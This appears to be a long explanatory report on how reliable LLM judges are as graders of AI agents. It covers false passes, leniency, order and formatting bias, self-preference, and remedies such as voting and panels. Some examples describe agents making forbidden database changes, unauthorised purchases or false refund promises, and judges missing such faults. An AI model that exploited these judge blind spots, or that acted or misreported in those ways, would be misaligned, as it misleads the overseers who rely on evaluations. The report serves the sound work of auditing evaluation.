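Judges can make similar mistakes with phone agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge model, there were 78 such runs, 71 of them false passes. The judges accepted partly finished work in 27 runs, and in 17 they accepted a screen that looked right without checking the answer on it.

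In the remaining 27, the agent had ignored a condition in the request, such as that the car park be the nearest one. A single wrong argument is easy to overlook in a long, otherwise correct record. Im cites a 2026 study by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the faults in runs that had reached the right final answer.

Sometimes the record lacks evidence the judge needs. The judge may not have access to the policy or, as with the refund that went through despite a time-out, the database. An agent judge can look these up, and *AJ-Bench* (2026) reports that judges with tools outperformed judges that only read the record.

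Missing evidence can also make a judge too strict. Wang, Gu and colleagues found 48 of these persistent errors with GPT-5-mini as the judge. In 30 of them, the judges had marked a successful run as a failure. In some of those runs, the agent had made a change that the screenshots didn't show.

A judge may also have all the evidence but lack the skill to interpret it. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act on photographs, documents and other images. It attributes 53% of failures to agents misreading an image in an otherwise correct workflow. To notice such a mistake, a judge has to read the image more accurately than the agent did. The paper combines LLM judges with state checks, which can catch a wrong number in the database without reading the image.

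### One set of runs, four graders

Im's study shows how much these errors can matter. Two agent models attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks three times each under four conditions, for 2,160 runs. Three conditions added automatic checks on the agent's database changes, but the checks did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

Im graded every run in four ways:

- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with the expected ones
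- an LLM judge, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025
- the same judge with the company's policy added to its prompt
- a minimal rule, which fails a run if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or made no change when the task called for one

The rule involves no language model. It doesn't check whether a change was the right one, only whether there should have been any.

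The judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of runs, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

By these counts, the judge passed about 96% of all runs. A program that passed every run would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time, less than three percentage points below the judge's agreement rate. Cohen's kappa is only about 0.07.

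### Which grader was closer to people?

A disagreement between two graders doesn't show which is wrong, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the runs. They read the policy and the full transcript but not the graders' verdicts or the expected answers. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They then met to settle their disagreements. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs.

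The benchmark's scoring matched the human labels on task correctness 81.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the judge. On the decision to change the database, it matched them 75.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the judge. Almost all of the judge's errors on task correctness were false passes.

Neither the benchmark nor the judge assessed policy compliance well. The benchmark matched the labels 65.3% of the time and the judge 67.2%, while calling every run compliant would have matched 68.8%. The two labellers also found this question difficult, and their kappa was only 0.31 even after they had clarified the criterion.

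Im then gave the 120 full transcripts to the judge and to stronger models, including gpt-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from 2026. The results below show that cutting the transcripts was not the main problem.

| Grader | Agreement with people on task correctness | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changes caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
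| gpt-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| gpt-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Minimal rule | 76.6% | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The policy made almost no difference to the small model but made the stronger one, gpt-5.6 Sol, much stricter. Sol caught every forbidden change, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 runs that people considered correct in every respect. A company using it as a release gate would have blocked good agents along with bad ones.

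*PROBE* (2026) found a similar tendency on four policy rules that people could apply easily. Two annotators, both authors of the paper, disagreed on only one of 208 items. Despite the clear rules, the LLM judge's agreement with the annotators was close to chance, and it flagged 77% of the items as violations.

The benchmark's scoring is also imperfect, since it failed nine of the 55 correct runs. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems in their grading or specification. Im used a later version, so that count may not apply, but faulty expected answers would lower even a good judge's agreement with the benchmark.

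### What 11 runs can show

The judge passed 10 or 11 of the 11 runs with a forbidden change, but this is a very small sample. For 10 of 11, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 59% to nearly 100%. For the six of 11 that gpt-5.6 Sol passed without the policy, the interval is 23% to 83%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because Im ran each task 24 times and several of the 11 runs may come from the same task.

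So the small judge probably misses most forbidden changes of this kind, but the sample can't establish that the stronger one misses fewer. Even if the judges differed on only four runs and gpt-5.6 Sol was right on all four, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight.

The rule was bound to catch all 11 runs, because it checks for one of the two conditions Im used to select them. The labellers had to have judged the decision wrong, and the agent had to have changed the database in a task that called for no change, which is what the rule checks. The rule's result on all 53 wrong decisions is more informative. It caught 24, compared with 34 for gpt-5.6 Sol, but the rule marked far fewer correct runs as failures.

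The rule also requires knowing in advance whether the database should change. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That would work for a question about baggage limits, which should never change a booking. For a refund request, whether to expect a change depends on the fare and the time of booking, and working that out is most of the problem.

The judge's leniency is much better established than its exact rate on forbidden changes. In about 434 of the 2,160 runs (20.1%), the judge passed a run that failed under both the rule and the benchmark's scoring. Im also cites Advani's separate study of 9,876 trajectories from the same benchmark. No judge in that study scored above 0.65 at ranking failed runs below successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

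### Showing the judge the right answer

If judges fail because they lack information, giving them the correct answer should help. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,808 synthetic business tasks. Five models wrote the sequence of tool calls for each task without executing it. Six judges then scored each sequence on its choice of tools, arguments, order of calls and how much of the request it covered.

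Verma and colleagues compared the judge's scores with scores computed by code. If the code gives a sequence 0.8 for its choice of tools and the judge gives it 1, the two scores have an alignment of 80%. Unrelated scores would have an alignment of about 50%.

On the hardest queries, with no correct answer to consult, all six judges had similar results, which Verma and colleagues put between 77% and 82%. Averaged over the five models that wrote the sequences, the judges' results ranged only from 77.9% to 79.7%, although the judges included both a small open model and leading commercial ones.

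Part of this apparent limit on what judges can do may come from the instruction to start from full marks, given to judges without a reference. A judge that gave every sequence full marks would have an alignment equal to the average quality of the sequences, however capable it was. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting point to half marks, alignment rose by 4.1 to 5.6 points for sequences from the two weakest models, but by at most one point for the other three. They conclude that task difficulty is the main cause for stronger agents.

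Showing the judges the correct sequence helped some and hurt others. It lowered average alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues found that the loss came mainly from the scores for order, because these judges penalised sequences that differed from the reference but would have worked equally well. The drop was largest on easy queries, where Gemini lost an average of 5.6 points. On hard queries, GPT-5.4 gained about one point.

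In a control experiment, Verma and colleagues gave Gemini the correct sequence for a different task. On medium and hard queries, its alignment was the same as with the correct sequence for the actual task, and 5.7 points lower than with no sequence. Having a reference seems to have changed how Gemini graded, whether or not the reference was relevant.

Other common remedies had mixed effects. Letting a judge reason before answering changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points. A structured rubric raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt for one pairing of judge and agent, but slightly lowered it on hard queries for another. The code is also an imperfect standard. One person who checked 120 hard records agreed with it on 92.7% of the scores.

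### Small faults in long research runs

Research agents, which search for sources and write reports, are harder to judge because their tasks have no single correct answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges of these agents in *Time to REFLECT*. They took existing runs and reports, used a language model to insert one fault at a known place, and had two annotators verify each pair of original and altered versions. They counted a judge as correct only if it scored the original higher.

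The best judges were correct on 45.7% of faults in reasoning, 54.5% of faults in tool use and 47.5% of faults in the final report. These rates do not mean the judges were guessing, because equal scores count as errors. A judge that always gives equal scores gets 0%, as Qwen3-32B did on reasoning. The inserted faults were deliberately small and plausible, so the results apply more to subtle mistakes than to runs that fail outright.

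The judges did considerably better when asked about one step at a time. On faults in reasoning, GPT-5.4 improved from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. But a judge that reads only one step can miss problems that become clear over the whole run, such as an answer that drifts away from the question. A team that wants to catch both kinds of fault may need to have judges check both single steps and whole runs.

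### Training agents on a judge's verdicts

Errors in judging have further consequences when developers use the verdicts to train an agent. Wang, Gu and colleagues first measured the accuracy of 30 judges, combining six methods with five models, on 931 phone-agent runs. Two to four graduate students had labelled each run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. A simple method that showed the model a sample of screenshots did about as well as the elaborate ones.

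They then trained the same phone agent in four ways, rewarding it according to a state check or one of three LLM judges:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy of its verdicts | Passes that were correct | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

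Agents trained with more accurate judges performed better, and the agents differed much more in performance than the judges did in accuracy. But the evidence is thin, because four results would fall in this order by chance one time in 12. Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest that false passes do the most damage, since they reward the agent for failing. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and Qwen fits this explanation, but that depends on using each agent's best result during training. GPT-5-mini fits less well, because it gave more false passes than GPT-5.2 and still produced a better agent.

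### When judges agree with people

Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *iPrefBench*. They tested phone agents on incomplete requests, such as booking the user's usual restaurant. On 100 runs, their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with human annotators about success or failure 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.94. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90.

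| | Im | Wang, Gu and colleagues | Ning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the run | The customer's instructions, and in some tests the policy | The task instruction | The user's profile, the hidden details and a rubric for the task |
| Question for the judge | Did the run succeed? | Did the run succeed? | Did it meet each criterion? |
| Runs that failed | About 43% | 47% | 52% to 74%, depending on the agent |
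| Agreement with people | 58% to 74% | 76% to 91% | 97% |

The most important difference is probably the information each judge had. Ning and colleagues' judge was given the restaurant, time and party size the user wanted, so it only had to check whether the agent had made that booking. Im's judge had to work out what a correct run would look like. Even with the policy, it had to decide how the rules applied to the case. AgentJudgeBench shows that giving a judge the answer can backfire, but its reference was a single sequence of calls. A list of required results leaves the agent free to reach them in any order.

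The studies also used different models, and Im's main judge was much older and smaller than Claude Sonnet 5. The difference in models explains part of the gap, since switching to gpt-5.6 Sol raised agreement from 60.4% to 73.7% without the policy. No study has changed the model, the information and the rubric one at a time on the same runs, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Failures were common in all three studies, so the gap isn't due to rare failures. But if a company's agent fails only 10% of the time, the same 97% agreement would give a lower kappa, about 0.83. A sample of 100 runs would also contain only about 10 failures, too few to measure how many the judge misses.

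How people made the labels also matters. Ning and colleagues' annotators labelled the same criteria that the judge used. Their agreement with the judge shows that it applies the rubric as people do, but not that the rubric is complete. If no criterion covers unauthorised purchases, the judge and the annotators can agree perfectly that a run succeeded even though the agent made one. Im's labellers used the policy and the transcript to decide whether the run was correct, which is a harder test and closer to what a company wants to know.

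A judge that agrees closely with people on individual criteria can also make larger errors in the final score. In one part of the *SkillForgeBench* comparison, a run of the judge gave full marks to 26% of the 50 tasks, while people gave full marks to 20%. If a task must meet ten criteria and the judge is right about each 96% of the time, the judge will get all ten right only about two-thirds of the time, assuming independent errors.

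## Bias and inconsistency in judges' verdicts

A judge can be consistent and still be biased. The judge in Im's study almost always gave the same verdict when it assessed a run twice, but it passed nearly every run, good or bad. Bias and inconsistency need separate tests, and fixing one often does nothing to reduce the other.

### How to test a judge

A company can detect inconsistency and several kinds of bias without knowing the correct verdicts, by altering something that shouldn't affect the grade and checking whether the verdicts change.

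| Change | What a shift in verdicts reveals |
|---|---|
| Grade the same run again | Inconsistency |
| Swap the order of two runs | Order bias, mixed with ordinary inconsistency |
| Reword the rubric but keep its meaning | Sensitivity to wording |
| Pad a run without improving it | Length bias |
| Replace the judge model | A difference in severity, but not which judge is right |

*Rating Roulette* (2025) calls the first of these self-reliability: a judge's agreement with itself over several gradings with the same prompt and settings.

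The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the order of the two runs is swapped. Suppose a judge picks the better run in each of 100 pairs of refund runs, then judges each pair again in the opposite order. It picks the same run both times in 80 pairs, whichever run comes first in 16, and whichever comes second in four. The flip rate is 20%. Over the 200 verdicts, the first position wins 80 + 32 = 112 times, or 56%, so the order bias, the distance from an even split, is 0.06. If ten of the 20 flips had favored the first position and ten the second, the flip rate would be the same but the order bias would be zero.

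Some of the flips may have nothing to do with order. If grading the pairs twice in the same order changes eight verdicts, roughly eight of the 20 flips would probably have happened anyway.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested language-model judges on pairs of chatbot answers by repeating the grading and by swapping the order of the answers. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves, so a company that only repeated the grading would have rated both as excellent. However, they had order biases of 0.192 and 0.125. If a judge never declares a tie, a bias of 0.192 means its choice changes on at least 38% of pairs when the order is swapped.

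### Order, length and formatting

Order bias was a major topic in early research on LLM judges. The older studies that Norman and colleagues cite found that judges changed their verdicts 25% to 50% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped. One plausible cause is that the first answer influences how the judge reads the second.

In tests of 21 models in spring 2026, 13 had an order bias of 0.05 or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.004) had almost none. But newer or larger models aren't always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.013 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Order bias matters most when a team asks a judge which of two versions handled a request better, since a judge that grades one run at a time doesn't compare runs.

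Length bias is harder to measure. Early studies found that judges favoured longer answers, perhaps because the people whose ratings helped train the models did too. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 judges. This low correlation is reassuring, but it doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If longer answers are better on average, even a fair judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length.

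Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether judges prefer longer answers by using pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On an index where zero means no preference, Llama and two Gemini models favoured the longer answer by 0.24 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was missing its ending, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

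The two studies also differ on order bias. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04 in every judge, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Norman and colleagues found 0.125. They may have calculated it differently, but a company still can't assume that a published figure applies to its own runs.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. The bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, and judges mostly favoured text with headings and bullet points over plain prose. If a new version of the refund agent puts its refusals in bullet points, its score could rise even though its decisions are the same.

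Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges describes a halo effect, in which good presentation raises the scores for unrelated criteria such as accuracy. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that the guidance also warns about confident-sounding but inaccurate answers that score well.

### The same tests for agents

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, adapts these tests to agents. The method starts with a correct trajectory and damages a copy in a known way, much as *Time to REFLECT* did with research agents. The judge compares the two in both orders and should always prefer the original, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand. KC defines nine kinds of damage:

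- change the value of an argument
- remove a required argument
- add a meaningless argument
- replace a tool's name with that of another tool in the run
- insert a call to an invented tool
- remove an intermediate step
- alter the result that a tool returned
- cut the trajectory off halfway
- append repeated steps that add nothing

For the refund agent, a team might copy a trajectory, change one digit of the booking number in the look-up, and ask the judge to choose between the copy and the original. If the judge picks the altered copy about half the time, it is not detecting wrong arguments. If it often picks a copy with repeated steps over the original, it favours longer trajectories.

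KC reports results only for written answers judged by one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so how current judges would perform on the agent tests is unknown. The judge kept the same choice for only 63% of English pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. The better answer won just 7 percentage points more often when it came first, so most of the reversals must have cancelled each other out. The judge chose the padded answer in three of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and ten of 40 Hindi ones (25%). These rates are rough because each language had only ten source answers.

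The agent tests have some weaknesses too. KC's example judge inputs include the task and the tool calls but no list of available tools, so the judge cannot check whether a tool exists. Removing a step doesn't always make a run worse, because the step may have been unnecessary. Comparing two nearly identical trajectories is also easier than grading one, so a judge may detect a wrong booking number when the right one is beside it but miss it in a live run.

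### Lenient and severe judges

Leniency is the most dangerous bias for a release gate because it produces false passes. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models checked whether feedback was valid. All of them accepted valid feedback more than 96% of the time, but they were much worse at catching invalid feedback. AICET attributes this to models being too agreeable. A model's general ranking didn't predict how well it did on this test.

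Some judges are harsher than others, so the same score can mean different things from different judges. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, inserted faults into coding agents' sessions and had models rate their severity, using 2,904 trajectories in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give harsher ratings than Claude Sonnet and Opus. If a company sends every run above a certain severity to a person, switching judges will change how many runs people review, even if the agent performs the same.

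The number of rules in a rubric also affects how strictly a judge applies them. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked judges about a rule on its own and then as part of a larger set. In one case, a chatbot had encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach of the rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but not when it checked the whole set. In almost all such contradictions, the verdict was more lenient for the larger set, and contradictions became more common as the set grew. So a judge given an airline's entire policy may enforce the 24-hour refund rule less strictly than one given only that rule. However, a contradiction doesn't show which verdict is right.

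### Does a judge favour its own family?

Developers often use the same company's models for the agent and the judge. Early studies found that judges rated their own writing more favorably. One suspected cause is familiarity. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that judges tend to give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. A model's own output would usually have low perplexity.

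Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse.

The best evidence on agents points the other way. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, tested phone agents on tasks such as booking a restaurant. Four people labelled 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and six models then judged the same runs:

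| Judge | Runs passed | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (the benchmark's usual judge) | 39.1% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.2% | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.5% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 0.51 |

Opus did not appear to favour its own work. It passed fewer runs than four of the other five judges did, and fewer than the human labellers, who passed 52 runs (40.6%) according to the paper's error counts. The paper also gives a human pass rate of 35.2%, which doesn't match those counts.

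Jang and colleagues usually use a GPT judge, which might favour the two agents they tested from the same company, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. To check, they had Gemini 3 Flash regrade about 500 of these agents' runs. Gemini passed 0.8 to 7.1 percentage points more of them than the GPT judge did, depending on the agent and its settings. This comparison could have hidden some favouritism if Gemini were more lenient in general, but it was stricter than the GPT judge on the Claude runs.

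Smaller samples with human labels are consistent with this. The GPT judge passed 11 of 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, where people passed 13, and 13 of 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash, where people passed 15. It was equally strict with both models, passing two fewer runs than people did in each case.

These results don't rule out self-preference in other settings. A phone agent's trajectory is mostly screenshots and taps, with little text written by the model. A customer-service agent writes much more, so its judge might still favour familiar phrasing.

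### What happens when the judge changes

Even without family bias, the choice of judge had a large effect in *iOSWorld*. GPT-5.4 rejected 27 runs that people had passed and passed one that they had failed. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini wrongly rejected eight runs and wrongly passed six. With 128 runs, chance could explain the differences in kappa among the top five judges, but probably not the gap between them and GPT-5.4.

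Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found a similar effect with research agents. They studied a benchmark in which agents write scientific papers and a judge, GPT-6-Astra, checks the papers' integrity, for example whether the reported numbers match the recorded results. A paper must meet every criterion to pass. The judge graded all 135 papers four times and gave the same verdict each time on 90% of the criteria. The overall integrity verdict varied for only 11 papers.

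Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same prompt and rubric. Claude passed 12, while the original judge had passed six. They disagreed on eight papers, of which Claude passed seven and failed one. Yet each judge was consistent across its own repeated gradings. On the few papers Claude graded more than once, its verdicts matched on 98% to 100% of the criteria.

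The difference in models may not be the only reason the judges disagreed, because the second judge also ran in different software with different access to files. Nobody checked the disputed criteria by hand, so the study can't show which judge was more accurate.

The second judge was most generous to agents from Anthropic, which also makes Claude Opus 5.5:

| Maker of the agent | Criteria failed by original judge | Criteria failed by second judge | Difference |
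|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% | −2.2 points |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% | −8.6 points |
| Makers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% | −3.8 points |

The differences between the groups are not statistically significant, although the pattern resembles favouritism. The pattern also depends on the measure. OpenAI's agents had few failures to begin with, and the second judge removed about 63% of them, compared with 51% for Anthropic's. The largest relative reduction was therefore for agents from a competitor of the judge's maker.

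### Why identical runs get different verdicts

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

Randomness in a judge's verdicts matters most in borderline cases. If a judge passes a run with probability p, two gradings of it will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 2% for a run the judge passes 99% of the time, and 50% for a run it passes half the time. An overall flip rate of 5% could therefore mean that the verdicts on 90% of runs never change and the judge passes each of the other 10% half the time. If those borderline runs decide whether an agent clears a threshold, the 5% average understates how unreliable that result is.

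In *iOSWorld*, the annotator who agreed least with the judge about overall success agreed with it most about individual criteria. Jang and colleagues infer that most disagreements are about runs that meet most but not all of the criteria.

Vague criteria create more borderline cases. The *iOSWorld* judge matched people on all 27 criteria about taps and selections, but disagreed with them on about 15% of the criteria about what the agent reported. People also find vague criteria difficult. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* advises teams to rewrite a rubric if their experts' agreement (kappa) is below 0.61. Im's two labellers scored well below that on policy compliance.

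Human annotators aren't perfectly consistent either. *Rating Roulette* notes that existing benchmarks don't record how often they agree with themselves, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked this for labels showing whether numbers in the papers had a proper source. An annotator relabelled 20 of the numbers without seeing the earlier labels and gave the same answer for 15.

The judge can also change. If a company requests a model by a general name, the provider may replace the version behind that name. Scores then change even though the agent and the rubric have not. Regrading a fixed set of old runs every week would reveal these shifts.

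### What the usual remedies fix

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Grade both orders | Order bias | Length, formatting and family bias |
| Repeat the grading and take a vote | Random variation | Every bias of that model |
| Use a panel of different models | Errors that the models don't share | Errors that they do share |
| Ask pass/fail questions | Disagreement about what each score means | Leniency and borderline cases |
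| Pin the model version | Changes caused by updates | Every bias of the pinned version |

A team can have the judge grade each pair in both orders, count a win only when the two verdicts agree, and treat the rest as ties. This doubles the number of judge calls. In the example of 100 pairs, it leaves 80 clear results. It doesn't correct a judge's preference for longer runs, because a padded run can still win in both orders.

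Repeated votes help only if the judge is usually right about the run. If a judge wrongly passes a particular failed run 20% of the time, a majority of three gradings will pass it about 10% of the time. If the judge wrongly passes it 90% of the time, the majority will pass it 97% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

The voting rule can also matter more than the number of votes. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Russell (2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, reduced false alarms. The company began to flag an output only if it failed every repeated grading. It also chose a judge model for each check and softened the rubrics. Together, the changes removed 99% of confirmed false alarms and raised the share of correct flags from 0.6% to 49%. The checks still caught every case in a synthetic set of severe failures.

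That set doesn't show what happened to milder failures. If a judge flags a mild failure 70% of the time, all three gradings will flag it only 34% of the time. This may be acceptable for monitoring, where staff can't read thousands of false alarms. But a release gate with the same rule would let more bad runs through, so it might need to pass a run only when every grading passes.

**Panels of different models** have produced mixed results. Apollo Research found that averaging different models' scores worked better than sampling one model repeatedly. But *Judging judges*, by the AI software vendor DataRobot, found that majority votes of three or five models were no more accurate than a single judge.

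Shared errors could explain the difference. If three judges each make independent errors on 20% of runs, their majority is wrong on about 10%. If each still errs on 20% of runs, but all three are wrong on the same 15% and err independently on the rest, the majority is wrong on about 16%. In *iOSWorld*, the judges other than GPT-5.4 agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.90, apparently also in kappa. That is generally higher than their agreement with people, which suggests that they shared some errors. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

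Majority votes work particularly poorly when judges are lenient. If three independent judges each pass 96% of correct runs but catch only 40% of failures, a majority vote catches about 35% of failures, fewer than one judge alone. Rejecting a run after a single "fail" catches 78% of failures but also rejects 12% of correct runs. AICET tested both kinds of rule. Its *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that measuring each judge's error rates on five human-labelled datasets and correcting for them halved the largest error of the best 14-model panel, to 1.2%.

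Asking judges pass/fail questions became popular advice before 2025. The consultant Hamel Husain argued for asking an expert whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, rather than for a score from 1 to 5 (summarised in Willison, 2024). This avoids arguments over whether a run deserves a 3 or a 4, but someone still has to decide what counts as a pass.

Asking a judge about each criterion separately can also help. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that many judges' overall verdicts don't follow from their own rubric scores. A team can avoid this by having code combine the individual verdicts. Asking about one rule at a time also avoids the leniency that Liao and colleagues found when judges were given many rules. However, it requires more calls and produces more false alarms. If a judge checks 50 rules separately and wrongly reports a breach of each 1% of the time, about 39% of faultless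 runs will be marked as breaking at least one rule, assuming independent errors.

Asking the judge to write a rationale before its verdict is a less certain remedy. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends it. Apollo Research found that built-in reasoning improved small judges substantially but made almost no difference to leading models. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, prompts for structured reasoning did not reliably make verdicts more consistent, but clearer rules and further training of the judge did.

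**Pinning the judge model's version** keeps scores comparable only until the provider retires that version. Before switching, a team can have the old and new versions grade the same runs. If the new judge passes 88% of them and the old one passed 82%, a six-point rise in the agent's next score may be due entirely to the change of judge.

Combining several corrections can bring larger gains. In Soumik's comparison of nine strategies, Claude Sonnet 4 improved the most, by 11.5 percentage points, while the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were not significant. Even so, no judge agreed with the benchmark labels more than 71% of the time.

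### Google's audit guidance

According to guidance reported by Lagonsin, teams should first grade the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary, since large variation suggests an ambiguous rubric. They should then compare the judge with human experts, using a measure such as kappa. Finally, they should use separate judges for separate criteria and run at least two different models on each output.

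The first step detects inconsistency, and the second can expose leniency that raw agreement would hide. The third is mainly useful for flagging errors, because when two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Their agreement proves little if both favour neat formatting. The steps in Lagonsin's account don't include swapping the order or padding a run, so a team that follows them would need to add those tests to check for the two biases the guidance warns about.

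## What can still be learned from an unreliable judge

Most release decisions depend on how an agent performs over many runs. For example, a team may want to know whether the new version of its refund agent settles more requests than the old one, and it can run each version hundreds of times. Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, argues that a grader too unreliable to trust on any one run can still be used to compare the two versions, because its errors average out. The argument comes from TensorZero, a company that makes software for building agents. The mathematics is sound, but it depends on a condition that real judges don't always meet.

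### Two agents and one judge

Let s be the share of successful runs that a judge passes, and f the share of failed runs that it passes. If an agent's true success rate is p, the judge's pass rate q is:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones. Agent A succeeds 70% of the time and agent B 80%. The judge passes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of A's runs and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 78% of B's. B still leads, but by 6 points instead of 10, because the judge multiplies any gap by the difference between its two pass rates, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same error rates as an example and shows that such a judge overrates every agent with a true success rate below 75% and underrates every agent above it.

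The same judge is unreliable on single runs. For B, about 8% of the runs it passes are failures (6 in every 78), and about 36% of the runs it rejects are successes (8 in every 22).

The smaller gap also means the team needs more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting B's lead at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 290 runs of each agent with a perfect grader and about 810 with this judge, if the runs are independent. A very lenient judge would require far more. The small judge in Im's study passed about 98.5% of the runs that the benchmark passed and 92% of those it failed. If the benchmark was right, that judge would shrink B's 10-point lead to about 0.6 points, and the team would need roughly 12,000 runs of each agent to detect it.

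### When more runs make the result worse

So far, s and f have been the same for both agents. Now suppose that A's failures are harder to spot. For example, A promises refunds that it never pays, while B's failures end in visible errors. If the judge passes 60% of A's failed runs, it passes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 81% of all A's runs. It still passes 78% of B's, so the weaker agent gets the higher score.

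The judge puts A ahead about 70% of the time with 100 runs of each agent, and about 95% of the time with 1,000 runs of each. Averaging removes random error but leaves any bias that differs between the agents. Mishler acknowledges that, with enough runs, the better agent comes out ahead unless the bias in favour of the worse one is larger than the true gap. In this example, the order reverses once the judge passes more than half of A's failures.

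This can happen even if the judge has no information about which agent it is grading. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that a judge's errors depend on the trajectory, and different agents produce different trajectories. They cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. An agent that reaches the right result by a longer route could therefore look much worse than it is. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and they note that it doesn't show that length caused the difference.

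*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that when a judge has the same error rates for every model, its judgments are enough to rank the models on pass/fail scores, but not on scores with three or more levels. Suppose failure is worth 0, partial success 1 and full success 2. For every agent, the judge scores failures and full successes correctly but usually marks partial success as failure, giving it 0.2 on average. An agent that always achieves partial success should average 1 but gets 0.2. One that fully succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise fails should average 0.8 and gets 0.8, so the judge wrongly ranks it first.

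### How well judges rank in practice

Mishler tested the argument on five tasks, with 25 versions of an agent per task and 50 runs of each version. A language model designed the graders using training examples, and code computed the correct scores.

| Task | Correlation with correct scores, single runs | Correlation, averages per version | Pairs of versions ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
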